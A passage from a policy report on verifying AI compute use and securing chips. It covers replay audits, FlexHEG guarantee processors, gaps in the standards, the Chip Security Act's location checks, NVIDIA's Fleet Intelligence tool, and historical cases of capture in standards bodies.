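The formula also assumes that re-running a job always reproduces an honest record and never a false one. If 1% of honest records failed to match because of small numerical differences, an honest operator would fail at least one of 300 checks 95% of the time, as often as the cheat in the table. One reader of the working draft warned that a cheat could hide among these false alarms until inspectors learned to ignore them.

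These differences come from rounding. A GPU rounds its results as it adds numbers, so adding them in a different order can change the last digits. The order can depend on how many requests the GPU is processing together. *LLM-42* (2026) describes this rounding effect as the source of varying answers from the same model.

Repeating a computation exactly therefore requires detailed records. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) lists what they should contain, including the GPU model, software versions, numerical format, random-number state and the other requests in the batch. Even complete records do not guarantee an exact match, because some operations may still produce different results.

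In a small-scale test, *ReplayAudit* (2026) reproduced 2,100 steps of fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, with every bit identical. The models had 7 to 14 billion parameters. Training a frontier model involves far more chips and software, and a critic of the working draft argued that one unpredictable component would prevent an exact match. The draft's author replied that common inference software already gives identical results under fixed conditions. The critic accepted this for inference but not for training. The author also suggests starting with inference and auditing finished models until training checks are ready, which seems sensible.

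An exact match can still be misleading. Baker and colleagues describe "training" code that overwrites the weights with finished values hidden in its data. Re-running the code would reproduce the model exactly, even though the real training happened elsewhere. An operator could also join records from two runs. If only one of 10,000 segments contained the join, checking 300 segments at random would have a 3% chance of including it.

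Inspectors can make such forgeries harder by requiring random starting weights and a random order for the training data, and by running a test that takes little compute on every segment. However, a fixed random order does not suit reinforcement learning in which the model generates new data as it trains. Baker and colleagues do not know which combination of tests would be enough.

Both sides also have to trust the machines that re-run the jobs, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes three separate clusters, one trusted by the operator, one by the inspector and one by a third party. The system would release a verdict only if all three agreed. The accelerators re-running a job would not see the operator's claimed result, so they could not copy it.

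Zero-knowledge proofs might remove the need for these trusted machines, because they let an operator prove that a computation produced a stated result without revealing the underlying data. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that the proofs still take a lot of computation to generate. One system needed 803 seconds on a GPU to prove a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. At that rate, 100 GPUs could produce about 11,000 proofs a day, enough to detect false results with 95% confidence if they made up 0.03% of those declared. Larger models would take more computation to check, and the proofs would still cover only declared work.

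### The FlexHEG guarantee processor

FlexHEG (Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee) would add a second, simpler processor to monitor each accelerator. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing the accelerator, its memory and this "guarantee processor" inside a tamper-proof enclosure. All data and instructions entering or leaving the accelerator would pass through the guarantee processor.

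During a training run, each guarantee processor could count its accelerator's operations and record hashes of the weights and data. It would sign these records and exchange them with the guarantee processors on the other accelerators. Together, they could produce a statement such as "this model used fewer than 10^26 operations" without revealing the exact number. They could also attest that no larger run had ever taken place on a given set of accelerators, but this would not cover accelerators without a guarantee processor.

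The guarantee processor could enforce rules as well as check them. Its firmware might stop a training run that exceeds a limit, or block the accelerator if the owner skipped a required update. Petrie and colleagues leave open whether the rules would be set by the chip's owner alone, a group of governments, or something in between.

According to Ansari, the designers recommend building the guarantee processor from an open-source root of trust such as Caliptra or OpenTitan. Caliptra could handle the device's identity and startup checks, but engineers would still have to design the part that monitors traffic at the accelerator's full speed. Ansari found no published estimate of how much this monitoring would slow the accelerator. The engineers could keep the monitoring circuits separate and use Caliptra unchanged, so the project would probably not need votes from Caliptra's four founders.

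Petrie and Aarne want the guarantee processor and the enclosure to work independently, so that different parties can design and make them. OCP could specify how the two parts fit together, much as it already does for accelerator boards and servers.

Estimated development time varies with the design. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early versions to compromise on security and support only simpler rules.

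### Ansari's ratings of 20 mechanisms

In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI: seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement. Some have more than one rating because their basic versions are closer to use than their secure ones.

| Rating | Monitoring and verification | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Cloud billing records, classification of cooperative customers' workloads, coarse power monitoring, trade data, physical inspections | Cloud access controls, export controls, licensing based on company reports |
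| Near-term | Classification that resists evasion, customer identity checks, software location checks, chip registries, attestation with commercial TEEs | Limits on external networks, controls on chipmaking supplies |
| Requires R&D | Operation counters on chips, TEE attestation of workloads, proof of training, FlexHEG claims, attestation that resists states | Off-switches, remote disabling, licences enforced by hardware |
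| Speculative | Training runs that need several parties' cryptographic approval | Network limits built into chips, political acceptance of remote disabling |

The methods that would give detailed proof of what chips computed are all in Ansari's "requires R&D" category, meaning they are plausible but have no working prototypes. The deployable methods rely mainly on business records, visits and coarse measurements.

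The ratings come from one researcher's review of published work, and some of that work is already out of date. For example, Ansari cites a 2025 source for the claim that GPU TEEs do not support several GPUs at once, but NVIDIA now supports eight in one confidential virtual machine. The low rating for workload attestation still seems fair, because a frontier training run uses thousands of GPUs.

A companion study, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), rated 20 mechanisms for overseeing models in use. Fifteen build on technology that large providers already run commercially. None was adequate against a highly capable state that deployed the model itself, so the commercial technology is better suited to checking cooperative companies than to verifying a treaty between rivals.

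### What the standards still lack

Ruiloba Portilla's survey of 84 standards found major gaps in the steps that should follow attestation. None specified tamper-evident logs of activity inside a TEE or a common way to commit to such logs with Merkle trees. None set rules for sampling and re-running jobs, or for producing a disclosure from private records. The survey concentrated on hardware, so formats from other fields could fill some of these gaps.

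Researchers have begun to use existing standards to log AI training. *AIBoMGen* (2026) produces signed records of a training job's model, dataset and settings. The records use CycloneDX and in-toto, two formats that software developers use to document what went into a program and how they built it. However, the prototype signs every record with one key that the platform controls, so an outsider has to trust the platform.

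*Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) proposes certificates for individual answers. Each would contain the time, the device's identity, and hashes of the request, answer and model weights. A TPM would sign each certificate, and each would link to the previous one, so deleting one later would leave a visible break.

These examples show that the missing log standard mostly needs an agreed set of fields. These would have to include chip-hours, operation counts and the details needed for exact replay. The log would also have to record idle and broken chips, because otherwise even an honest operator's logged hours would fall short of the total for all its chips.

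The other gaps need different kinds of expertise:

| Missing piece | What exists already | Plausible venue |
|---|---|---|
| Fields for activity logs | CycloneDX, in-toto and the IETF's EAT | IETF, with OCP defining the accelerator's readings |
| Commitments to activity records | Merkle trees | IETF |
| Signed operation counts | Performance counters on GPUs | OCP for the counters, DMTF for the messages |
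| Checks on software during a long run | TPM and DICE measurements at startup | TCG |
| Rules for sampling and re-running jobs | Sampling formulas and small experiments | NIST for test methods, a regulator or treaty for thresholds |
| Privacy-preserving disclosure | TEEs and signed attestation results | IETF for the format, a regulator or treaty for the contents |

Ruiloba Portilla suggests the IETF as the natural place to connect these pieces, since verification involves messages between organizations. The IETF is a good choice for log and commitment formats because it has already published a design for Merkle-tree logs of website certificates. But it has no special expertise in how GPUs round numbers or count operations.

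OCP's members have the relevant expertise. According to Ansari, NVIDIA's H100 GPUs already count operations and the data they exchange, but these counters are meant for debugging and firmware can access them. OCP could require counters that ordinary firmware cannot reset, and DMTF could extend SPDM to report the counts with a signature.

Someone also has to define what counts as an operation. If software repeats a calculation to save memory, the operator might count it once and the inspector twice. NIST could publish a counting method, but the size of the limit and the acceptable risk of missing a violation are political choices. An engineering committee that chose 95% confidence, for example, would be deciding how much cheating to accept under a treaty.

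### Customers will pay for some of this

AI providers have a commercial reason to prove which model they are running. Ruiloba Portilla notes that business customers have no cryptographic proof that they are getting the model in their contract. According to *Separating Intelligence from Inference*, healthcare, legal and financial organizations increasingly need records showing which model produced an answer. They have reason to want better evidence than the provider's logs, which the provider could alter.

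Some of the technology is useful for other reasons. *LLM-42* reports that users increasingly ask for software that gives the same answer every time. A provider that met this demand would also make it easier for an inspector to re-run its jobs.

Regulators create much less demand. Ansari found that the EU, US and UK all relied on companies' own compute figures and none had set up an independent technical check. The US reporting order is no longer in force, and the UK's testing program is voluntary. So an operator that bought equipment to verify its reports would be paying for evidence that no regulator requires.

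The verification equipment could be affordable. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* sets a target of keeping its cost below 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%. For a site with 40,000 of the older H100s, at $30,000 each, the GPUs would cost $1.2 billion, so the 1% target would allow $12 million for verification. A government that wanted the evidence could pay that amount itself.

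Commercial demand could therefore produce the log formats, signed hashes and repeatable software that regulators would also need. But it is unlikely to produce proof that the records are complete. A provider could give every customer a genuine certificate and still train a secret model on its other chips, and no customer would have a reason to pay to look for it.

### Privacy and trade secrets

The records that make verification possible are among the most sensitive in the data center. They can include customers' questions, training data, code and model weights. Ansari argues that privacy concerns are greater for inference than for training, because checking individual requests directly affects the people who make them.

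Supporters reply that the inspector never needs to see this material. The operator can keep the data on its own site and release only hashes and verdicts. IFP makes a similar case for guarantee processors. A thousand pass-or-fail results contain at most 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, which is too few to contain a model's weights. But a single bit can reveal a trade secret if the question is whether a company uses a particular technique. The parties would have to agree on which questions can be asked as well as how much data can be released.

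Even with hashes, an operator must keep the original data, or be able to recreate it, for as long as an inspector might ask for it. This could conflict with a promise to delete customers' conversations. A standard could reduce the conflict by setting a short audit period and requiring deletion afterwards, although this would limit later investigations.

Another objection is that a device that can inspect every computation could be used for surveillance. Baker and colleagues would limit verification to operations that use thousands of AI chips for several months, which would exclude most universities and small companies. David "davidad" Dalrymple, who developed the original FlexHEG concept, wants the hardware to have no covert surveillance channel. Petrie and colleagues want its design to be fully open source so every party can inspect it.

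Open designs would make a hidden channel easier to find, but they would not stop an authorized update from making the device report more. Requiring several independent parties to approve each update would make such an update harder to push through. It would also slow urgent security fixes, unless the parties agreed on a faster procedure for changes that do not change the reporting rules.

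## What would make companies adopt such requirements?

Companies tend to adopt an optional security feature when someone they depend on makes it a condition of doing business. Cloud companies, for example, have required their suppliers to undergo firmware audits. In November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it would require some of its customers to use a tool that checks where GPUs are, and by early December Congress was close to requiring location checks. No one with similar leverage has yet backed demands that AI companies prove what their chips computed.

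### Who can make a feature a condition

| Source of pressure | What it can withhold | Whom it reaches | Feature it suits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler purchasing | Orders | Chipmakers and component suppliers | Firmware attestation and audits |
| Government purchasing | Federal contracts | Companies that want federal business | Weight protection |
| Export conditions | Export licences | Foreign buyers of US-designed chips | Checks on a chip's location and owner |
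| Insurance | Cover, or a lower premium | Companies that buy cover | Weight protection |
| Statute | Permission to operate | Everyone within the law's scope | Usage verification |

Hyperscalers can act fastest. Microsoft, for example, made S.A.F.E. reviews a condition for signing other companies' boot software, and it didn't need a committee vote to do so. But hyperscalers have little reason to order equipment that would be used to inspect them.

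A government buyer can ask for features that mainly benefit the public, such as protection against foreign states. Its leverage depends on how much a company wants the contract. Export conditions are powerful as long as foreign buyers can't get equally good chips elsewhere, but they don't affect chips that stay in the United States.

Insurance looks like the weakest of the five ways to get companies to adopt these requirements. An insurer prices only the losses its customer would bear, so premiums would not reflect the wider harm from stolen model weights. Only a statute could compel a company that has good reasons to refuse.

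The TPM, the security chip that TCG specifies, spread through two of these routes. In 2007 the US Department of Defense told its buyers to choose computers with a TPM where one was available. Microsoft required TPM 2.0 in new Windows 10 computer models from July 2016 and made it a condition for Windows 11 in 2021. After that, PC makers could hardly leave it out. Both organizations had their own uses for the chip, such as protecting disk-encryption keys, yet 14 years passed between the defense rule and Windows 11. Requirements like these can put the hardware in place, but neither one obliged a computer's owner to send measurements to an outsider, so something else has to prompt that reporting.

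### RAND's four models

RAND has looked at how a government or an industry might enforce security standards for AI developers. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven US compliance regimes, in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed experts from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. They then outlined four approaches and rated each one:

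| Approach | Who runs it | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | A new institute in the Commerce Department, under a new law | High | High | High |
| Authorization for federal use | An extension of the government's existing cloud-approval program | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | A consortium with committees for standards, disputes and compliance | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
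| Self-regulation with government support | Each company | Low | Low | Low |

Under the first approach, every developer of a high-risk model would register it and submit a security plan. Government staff would inspect sites in person and try to break in, and the regulator could suspend a company's operations. Under the second, an outside assessor would audit companies that want to sell to federal agencies, and a company that failed could lose its authorization. These requirements could not be too strict, or companies would stay away.

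Joining the industry consortium would be voluntary, but its rules would bind members. It could withdraw a company's certificate and publish the reason. Mitch and colleagues expect its standards to be weaker, since a consortium has to attract members, though they think companies might follow rules more sincerely if they had helped to write them. Under the fourth approach, which has no enforcement, the government would share intelligence, help set standards, and give developers access to its penetration testers and staff vetting.

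These ratings are judgments, and they concern AI developers. A developer that rents its machines would have to pass the hardware requirements on to the data-center operator by contract, and the operator would have to pass them on to the chipmaker.

Other industries' experience is more useful here than the ratings. Oversight bodies set up all seven regimes because they believed market forces alone would not produce adequate safeguards. Mitch and colleagues found that a working regime needs an institution with authority and expertise, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance, and a way to enforce it. Where one of these was underdeveloped, fewer companies complied and security gaps were more frequent. An institution can also lose its legal authority, as the US program for securing chemical plants did in July 2023, when Congress let it expire.

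By this measure, OCP has requirements in S.O.L.I.D. and a form of verification in S.A.F.E., but it leaves enforcement to buyers. The SL5 overlay so far has only requirements.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act, a US bill meant to stop the smuggling of AI chips to China, is the best current test of whether law can make a hardware feature normal. One estimate, reported in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), is that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced AI chips to China in 2024 and 2025. That figure is very uncertain because researchers have to infer it from the schemes that investigators have found.

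Sponsors introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on March 26, 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. The committee's version would have the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" on exported advanced chips. The mechanism must allow reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. Commerce would also write a rule on reporting suspected diversion and tampering. FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026), which supports the bill, adds that the mechanisms must not affect how a chip functions and that chips exported for non-AI uses would be exempt.

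Congress leaves the choice of mechanism to Commerce. The options include periodic inspections or inventories at the buyer's site, and "ping-based" checks, which estimate a chip's location from how quickly it responds to a signal. An earlier draft on the House Rules Committee website also lists periodic certifications by a US-headquartered company. Rehman, who is not a lawyer, writes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that one mechanism is enough, and objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so a smuggler could move chips back before the auditors arrive. Commerce could fix this in its rule by requiring short-notice visits, but the definition doesn't require it to.

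The deadlines have also become longer. Rehman compares the committee's text with the original:

| Step | May 2025 text | March 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| A mechanism on exported chips | 180 days after enactment | One year |
| A rule on reporting diversion and tampering | 180 days | One year |
| An assessment of stronger mechanisms | One year | Two years |
| A requirement for stronger mechanisms | Mandatory if Commerce finds them appropriate | Optional, up to two years after the assessment |

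If the March text became law in December 2026, the first mechanisms would be due by December 2027, but the stronger ones might not arrive until the end of 2030. The first deadline practically limits Commerce to methods that work on existing chips, because the text calls for techniques that are feasible on the date of enactment. The March text also required the rule to include a reporting requirement, but under a version dated June 28, published by the House Rules Committee (2026), the rule "may include" one.

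In July, members of Congress moved to add the bill and two other export measures to the annual defense bill, and Beijing denounced the plan (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures for the first time on December 3 (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). He was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

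As of December 4, the leaders had not released the final text of the defense bill. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act will probably become law if it stays in the bill. Congress could still remove it, as it removed a related chip measure from the previous year's bill after NVIDIA lobbied against that measure.

### What a location check can show

A ping-based check needs a trusted server at a known place, called a landmark. The landmark sends the chip a signal, and the chip returns a reply signed with its own key. No signal travels faster than light, so the time this takes sets an upper limit on the chip's distance:

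maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light in optical fiber travels about 200,000 kilometers a second, so each millisecond of round-trip time corresponds to about 100 kilometers of distance. If a chip is supposed to be in Malaysia and a landmark server in Singapore gets its reply in 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 400 kilometers from the server. A reply from Shenzhen, roughly 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, would take at least 26 milliseconds, or 17 at the speed of light in empty space.

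A slow network or signature can only make a chip seem farther away than it is. An honest operator may therefore fail a check and have to repeat it, but a smuggler cannot make a chip in China seem close to Singapore by adding delays. However, a smuggler who extracted the chip's key could answer from a decoy machine in the approved country. The memory attacks of 2025 and 2026 took keys from CPUs and not from GPUs, but the risk of extraction is a reason to protect the key as carefully as S.O.L.I.D. calls for.

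In 2026, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published a comparison of methods for locating chips. They assessed whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria. Inspections by mail or video, inventory software, GPS, and estimates based on a chip's network connections all fell short on security, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify.

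Because the bill would let Commerce accept inventory monitoring, this finding means a method could satisfy the law but fail CSET's test. CSET recommends that Commerce at first allow any method that meets the four criteria.

The team also simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare costs, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks. CSET still sees inspections as a useful supplement for following up on suspicious results and warns that ping-based checks have serious limitations.

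CSET puts the accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That distance corresponds to about a third of a millisecond of signal travel time. This is accurate enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but an inspector who needs to know that a server never left its building would still need seals or cameras. A chip that is switched off or disconnected does not respond, which gives investigators a lead but not the chip's location.

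A location check also doesn't show who is using the chip or for what. A Chinese company can rent a GPU in Malaysia over the internet, and the GPU will pass every location check.

*Transformer*'s 2025 article *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives cost estimates from IAPS. The firmware update might cost less than $1 million. The system would also need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The higher figure would buy about 400 H100 GPUs at $30,000 each. These estimates don't include investigators to follow up failed checks, and smuggling cases that cross several countries take a lot of work to investigate. Still, the firmware and servers would cost little compared with the smuggling they would help detect. The Financial Times found that smugglers had moved more than $1 billion of NVIDIA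 chips into China in three months.

### "Potentially infeasible"

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes NVIDIA, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But in November Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said NVIDIA's representatives had responded in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". His account comes from Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarizes an interview in MIT Technology Review. NVIDIA's representatives put nothing in writing, and the company did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

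Foster's account comes from one side of a private conversation, so it would be weak evidence on its own. But the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports location checks, quotes NVIDIA as calling software-based checks "technically feasible to develop", and researchers have demonstrated a prototype on H100 chips. The association could fairly reply that one company's prototype doesn't prove that every exporter can run the checks worldwide, but that gives little reason to think the checks might be impossible.

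Trade groups had also sought delay on other grounds, asking in July 2025 for a "comprehensive technical feasibility and standardization review process" before any legislation, as Transformer reports. Companies had little reason to start such a review while the feature remained optional, even though a standard would let every chipmaker build the same check. The CAIS Action Fund similarly objects to the demand that someone validate the technology "at a global deployment scale" before the law can take effect, because nobody can do that without deploying it.

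NVIDIA's public objection was about trust. After Chinese authorities questioned the security of its chips in 2025, the company said they contained no "kill switches" or backdoors and argued that such features were a bad idea. It worried that foreign customers would view any tracking the same way and buy from someone else. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that the required mechanisms would also give attackers something to exploit.

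Transformer points out that a ping-based check needs neither a kill switch nor a backdoor. It does not reveal the data a chip is processing, and it gives only a rough location. NVIDIA's argument therefore seems weak as an objection to the basic check, but it is stronger as an objection to what might follow. The bill already provides for an assessment of stronger mechanisms, and Foster intends to introduce another bill under which an advanced GPU would need a licence to operate, verified before the GPU could connect. A government that could refuse the licence could stop the chip from working, which is close to what NVIDIA said it feared.

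### NVIDIA's location tool becomes mandatory

NVIDIA had meanwhile built much of what the bill's supporters wanted. Its free, open-source Fleet Intelligence software, introduced in 2025, lets customers monitor their GPUs, check their integrity cryptographically and prove where they are. It assesses location from server readings and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

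The tool was optional at first. In May 2026, *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) was still urging Congress to make location verification "a standard practice". On November 30, NVIDIA announced that it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out GPUs) outside the United States, but gave no start date. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security uses the records in its audits, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026).

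Between May and November, NVIDIA's political position changed much more than the technology did. Congress was about to question its chief executive, Jensen Huang, about reports that its most advanced chips had reached China. There were also reports of Huang's relationship with a person whom US officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence, which Huang disputes. Lawmakers and advocates told Reuters that the news had made chip legislation more likely to pass (republished in Deccan Chronicle as *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access*, 2026). The scandal and the prospect of a law seem to have persuaded NVIDIA after a year of technical argument had failed to.

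New export rules pushed in the same direction. On November 16 the Bureau of Industry and Security announced a rule on remote access to advanced chips. An overseas data center now needs a US licence to supply more than 12 million points of processing performance to companies headquartered in China, according to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026). If the rule uses Commerce's usual way of scoring chips, the limit is about 760 H100s. Data centers already above it have until February 17, 2027 to comply.

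This rule gets closer to usage verification than the Chip Security Act does, because compliance depends on who is using the chips. But the evidence still comes mostly from operators' own reports. Faisal, citing a report in The Information, writes that NVIDIA now asks neoclouds for lists of their customers and how much capacity each one needs before it allocates any GPUs. Because GPUs are in short supply, a neocloud that refused might get none.

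One buyer's reaction suggests that an export condition can work well. Richard Rudometkin, a vice president at International Computer Concepts, a US company with customers in Malaysia, complained that honest customers now faced a new layer of checks (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). But he said that if promising to install Fleet Intelligence would help get approval, "by all means, we're going to do it."

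NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence still has limited coverage. It covers more than 100,000 GPUs, about as many as two and a half of the 100-megawatt sites described earlier would hold, and less than a quarter of the number that smugglers may have taken to China in two years. The new requirement doesn't apply to US data centers, and the tool doesn't cover competitors' chips. NVIDIA also decides what the tool records. If Commerce accepted it as a chip security mechanism, AMD or Google would need an equivalent, and the department would have to judge each one separately unless a standard set requirements for all of them.

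### How US law can adopt a private standard

Congress can name private standards in statutes, but agencies adopt them more often. The Office of Management and Budget's preference for consensus standards is based on the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995. An agency usually makes a standard binding by "incorporating it by reference", which means that its regulation cites the document and the cited text has the same legal force as if the agency had printed it in full.

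The Director of the Federal Register must approve each incorporation by reference, and the document must be reasonably available to the people affected. That favors OCP and the IETF, which publish their specifications free of charge. Each approval covers only one edition, so although S.O.L.I.D. can ask for "SPDM 1.5 or later", a federal regulation would have to name a version and go through another rulemaking to move to the next one. For a fast-changing protocol, an agency might do better to write the security goal into its rule and list acceptable specifications in guidance.

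Contracts are easier to use than new laws, because an agency can require that the products it buys meet a specification, sometimes even one written by a consortium. It could already ask for accelerators with a published S.A.F.E. report.

The Chip Security Act would give Commerce an obvious occasion to use a private standard. The department is to issue "standards" for these mechanisms, according to the bill's official title as listed in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). The bill's main provisions on mechanisms, deadlines and reporting do not mention OCP, TCG, DMTF, PCI-SIG, the IETF or ASHRAE, but Commerce could still borrow from them. SPDM, now an international standard, already defines how a chip signs a reply to a random number, which is half of a ping-based check. None of the attestation specifications described earlier covers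 the other half, including where to place landmark servers, how to time the reply, and how many failures should trigger a report.

A standards body that wanted to write those rules would have about a year from enactment. OCP or DMTF could plausibly draft them in that time if chipmakers cooperated, but ASHRAE's reviews for a single addendum took most of a year. The Commerce Department does not have to wait for any of them. Its November rule on remote access took effect three days after the announcement.

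## How have technical standards been captured before?

Capture means steering a standards process toward the interests of one group at the expense of the people the standard should serve. Lobbying a committee in public, as cloud companies did in the 2010 dispute over cooling rules, is not capture in itself. The disputes below are famous because lawsuits, leaks or public campaigns drew attention to them, so they can't be used to estimate how often capture happens. They are also few compared with the roughly 32,000 standards that more than 420 private organizations had issued in the United States by 1984, according to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission's *Brief of the United States and the Federal Trade Commission Amicus Curiae*.

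### The boiler code and a competitor's letter

In the 1970s, a manufacturer used a committee of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) to damage a rival without changing the standard. ASME's boiler code required heating boilers to have a device that cut off the fuel when the water ran low, because a boiler that runs dry can explode. By 1982, 46 states had adopted the code, so a device that appeared to violate the code was hard to sell.

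McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for these devices. Its rival Hydrolevel sold a version with a short time delay, so that surging and bubbling water would not shut off the fuel too early. In early 1971, an important customer switched to Hydrolevel.

John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, helped draft a letter asking ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay met the code, and another McDonnell & Miller executive sent it. ASME's staff passed the letter to Hardin, who could answer it alone by treating the reply as "unofficial". He wrote that a time delay would leave "no positive assurance" that the water stayed at a safe level. An ASME employee signed the reply without checking it and sent it on ASME stationery.

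The reasoning was faulty, because a cutoff mounted slightly higher could allow for the delay and still stop the fuel in time. But McDonnell & Miller's salespeople used the letter to tell customers that Hydrolevel's product failed the code. When Hydrolevel complained, ASME's committee conceded that the code did not prohibit time delays, but added a warning that James had suggested. ASME later investigated and concluded that all its officials had acted properly, but it never discovered that James had helped write the original question. His role became public only when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in 1975. An internal McDonnell & Miller recommendation from 1973 praised James's skill in getting code-making bodies to "legislate" in favor of the company's products.

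Hydrolevel sued, and before the trial it sold all its assets, except the lawsuit, for salvage value. In *American Soc'y of Mechanical Eng'rs v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982), the US Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that ASME was liable for antitrust violations by volunteers who appeared to act with its authority, even if they meant to benefit only their employers. The majority reasoned that holding ASME liable only for acts it had approved would encourage it to know as little as possible about what its volunteers did.

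The dissenters thought an association could not adequately protect itself against such claims. They feared that ASME would stop answering questions about its codes. It received 20,000 to 30,000 questions a year about the boiler code alone. They also objected that the trial court had ordered ASME to pay about $7.5 million, while McDonnell & Miller had settled for $725,000. An appeals court had found the larger sum excessive and ordered a new calculation.

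ASME's reforms support the majority. After the affair, the society continued to answer technical questions but began publishing its written answers, and in a few cases a review led it to issue a correction.

### A packed vote on plastic conduit

The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) publishes an electrical code that many states and cities adopt into law. The code lists the types of conduit (protective tubing for wires) that builders may use. In 1978, Indian Head proposed adding its flexible plastic conduit, which competed with steel conduit. The panel responsible for that part of the code approved the product in December 1979, but members at NFPA's 1980 annual meeting still had to confirm the decision.

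Allied Tube & Conduit and other steel companies agreed to sign up new members just before the meeting. Allied alone paid the dues and expenses of 155 people, including employees and sales agents, and the proposal lost by four votes.

A jury found that packing the meeting had "subverted" NFPA's consensus process and awarded Indian Head $3.8 million. The trial judge threw out the verdict, reasoning that governments adopted the code so routinely that influencing NFPA resembled petitioning a legislature, which antitrust law allows. On appeal, the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission argued that NFPA was a private body and that the right to petition the government did not extend to it. They added that companies could generally still give a committee accurate information about safety problems with a competitor's product.

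In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.*, the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 for Indian Head on June 13, 1988 (Ballotpedia). Under the ruling, a company with a financial stake can face antitrust liability for conspiring to influence a private standards body, even if governments widely adopt that body's standards (LexPlug).

NFPA's technical review worked, since the panel approved the conduit, but the final vote was open to anyone who joined in time. Later rules let only people who have been members for 180 days before the meeting vote, according to Cabling Installation & Maintenance's *What happens in Vegas stays in Vegas*. This would have excluded Allied's last-minute recruits, but a company that planned half a year ahead could still recruit voters. NFPA also treats the members' votes as recommendations to its Standards Council, which gives companies less reason to buy them (NFPA,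 2024).

### Rambus and the memory standard

JEDEC is an industry body that writes standards for computer memory. Rambus, a member in the 1990s, develops and licenses memory technology but does not make chips, as Glazer (2007), an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), explained. JEDEC approved the SDRAM standard in 1993 and an improved version, DDR, in 1998. DDR contained four inventions that Rambus had patented, according to Quimbee's *Rambus Inc. v. FTC*. Rambus later sought royalties from companies that used the standards.

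JEDEC told members in its guidelines to disclose any patents or patent applications that would affect a standard. Before JEDEC approved a standard, the owners of those patents also had to promise to license them on reasonable and nondiscriminatory terms, according to Troutman's *In the Matter of Rambus, Inc*. The FTC concluded in 2006 that Rambus had gained an unlawful monopoly by concealing its patent plans, and it later capped the royalties Rambus could charge.

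The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned that decision in *Rambus Inc. v. F.T.C.* (2008). If Rambus had disclosed more, JEDEC might have chosen a different technology, or it might have kept Rambus's and obtained a promise of reasonable royalties. The court was willing to assume that keeping JEDEC from choosing a different technology would have harmed competition. But Mondaq's *DC Circuit Reverses Federal Trade Commission in Important Standard Setting Case* explains that the FTC had not proved JEDEC would have done so, and had acknowledged that the evidence was insufficient. Higher royalties alone did not make the conduct unlawful monopolization.

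The court also questioned whether Rambus had broken JEDEC's disclosure policy, according to *Rambus Ruling Overturned*. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2009, as Tallman notes. The European Commission's separate case ended that year when Rambus agreed to limit its royalties.

It is therefore still disputed whether Rambus captured the standard or just took advantage of unclear rules. JEDEC could have avoided much of the argument by specifying whether members had to disclose patent applications they were only planning to file. A rule that made undisclosed patents free for users of the standard would also have helped, because nobody would have had to prove what the committee would have chosen if the patents had been disclosed.

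### A random-number generator with a possible back door
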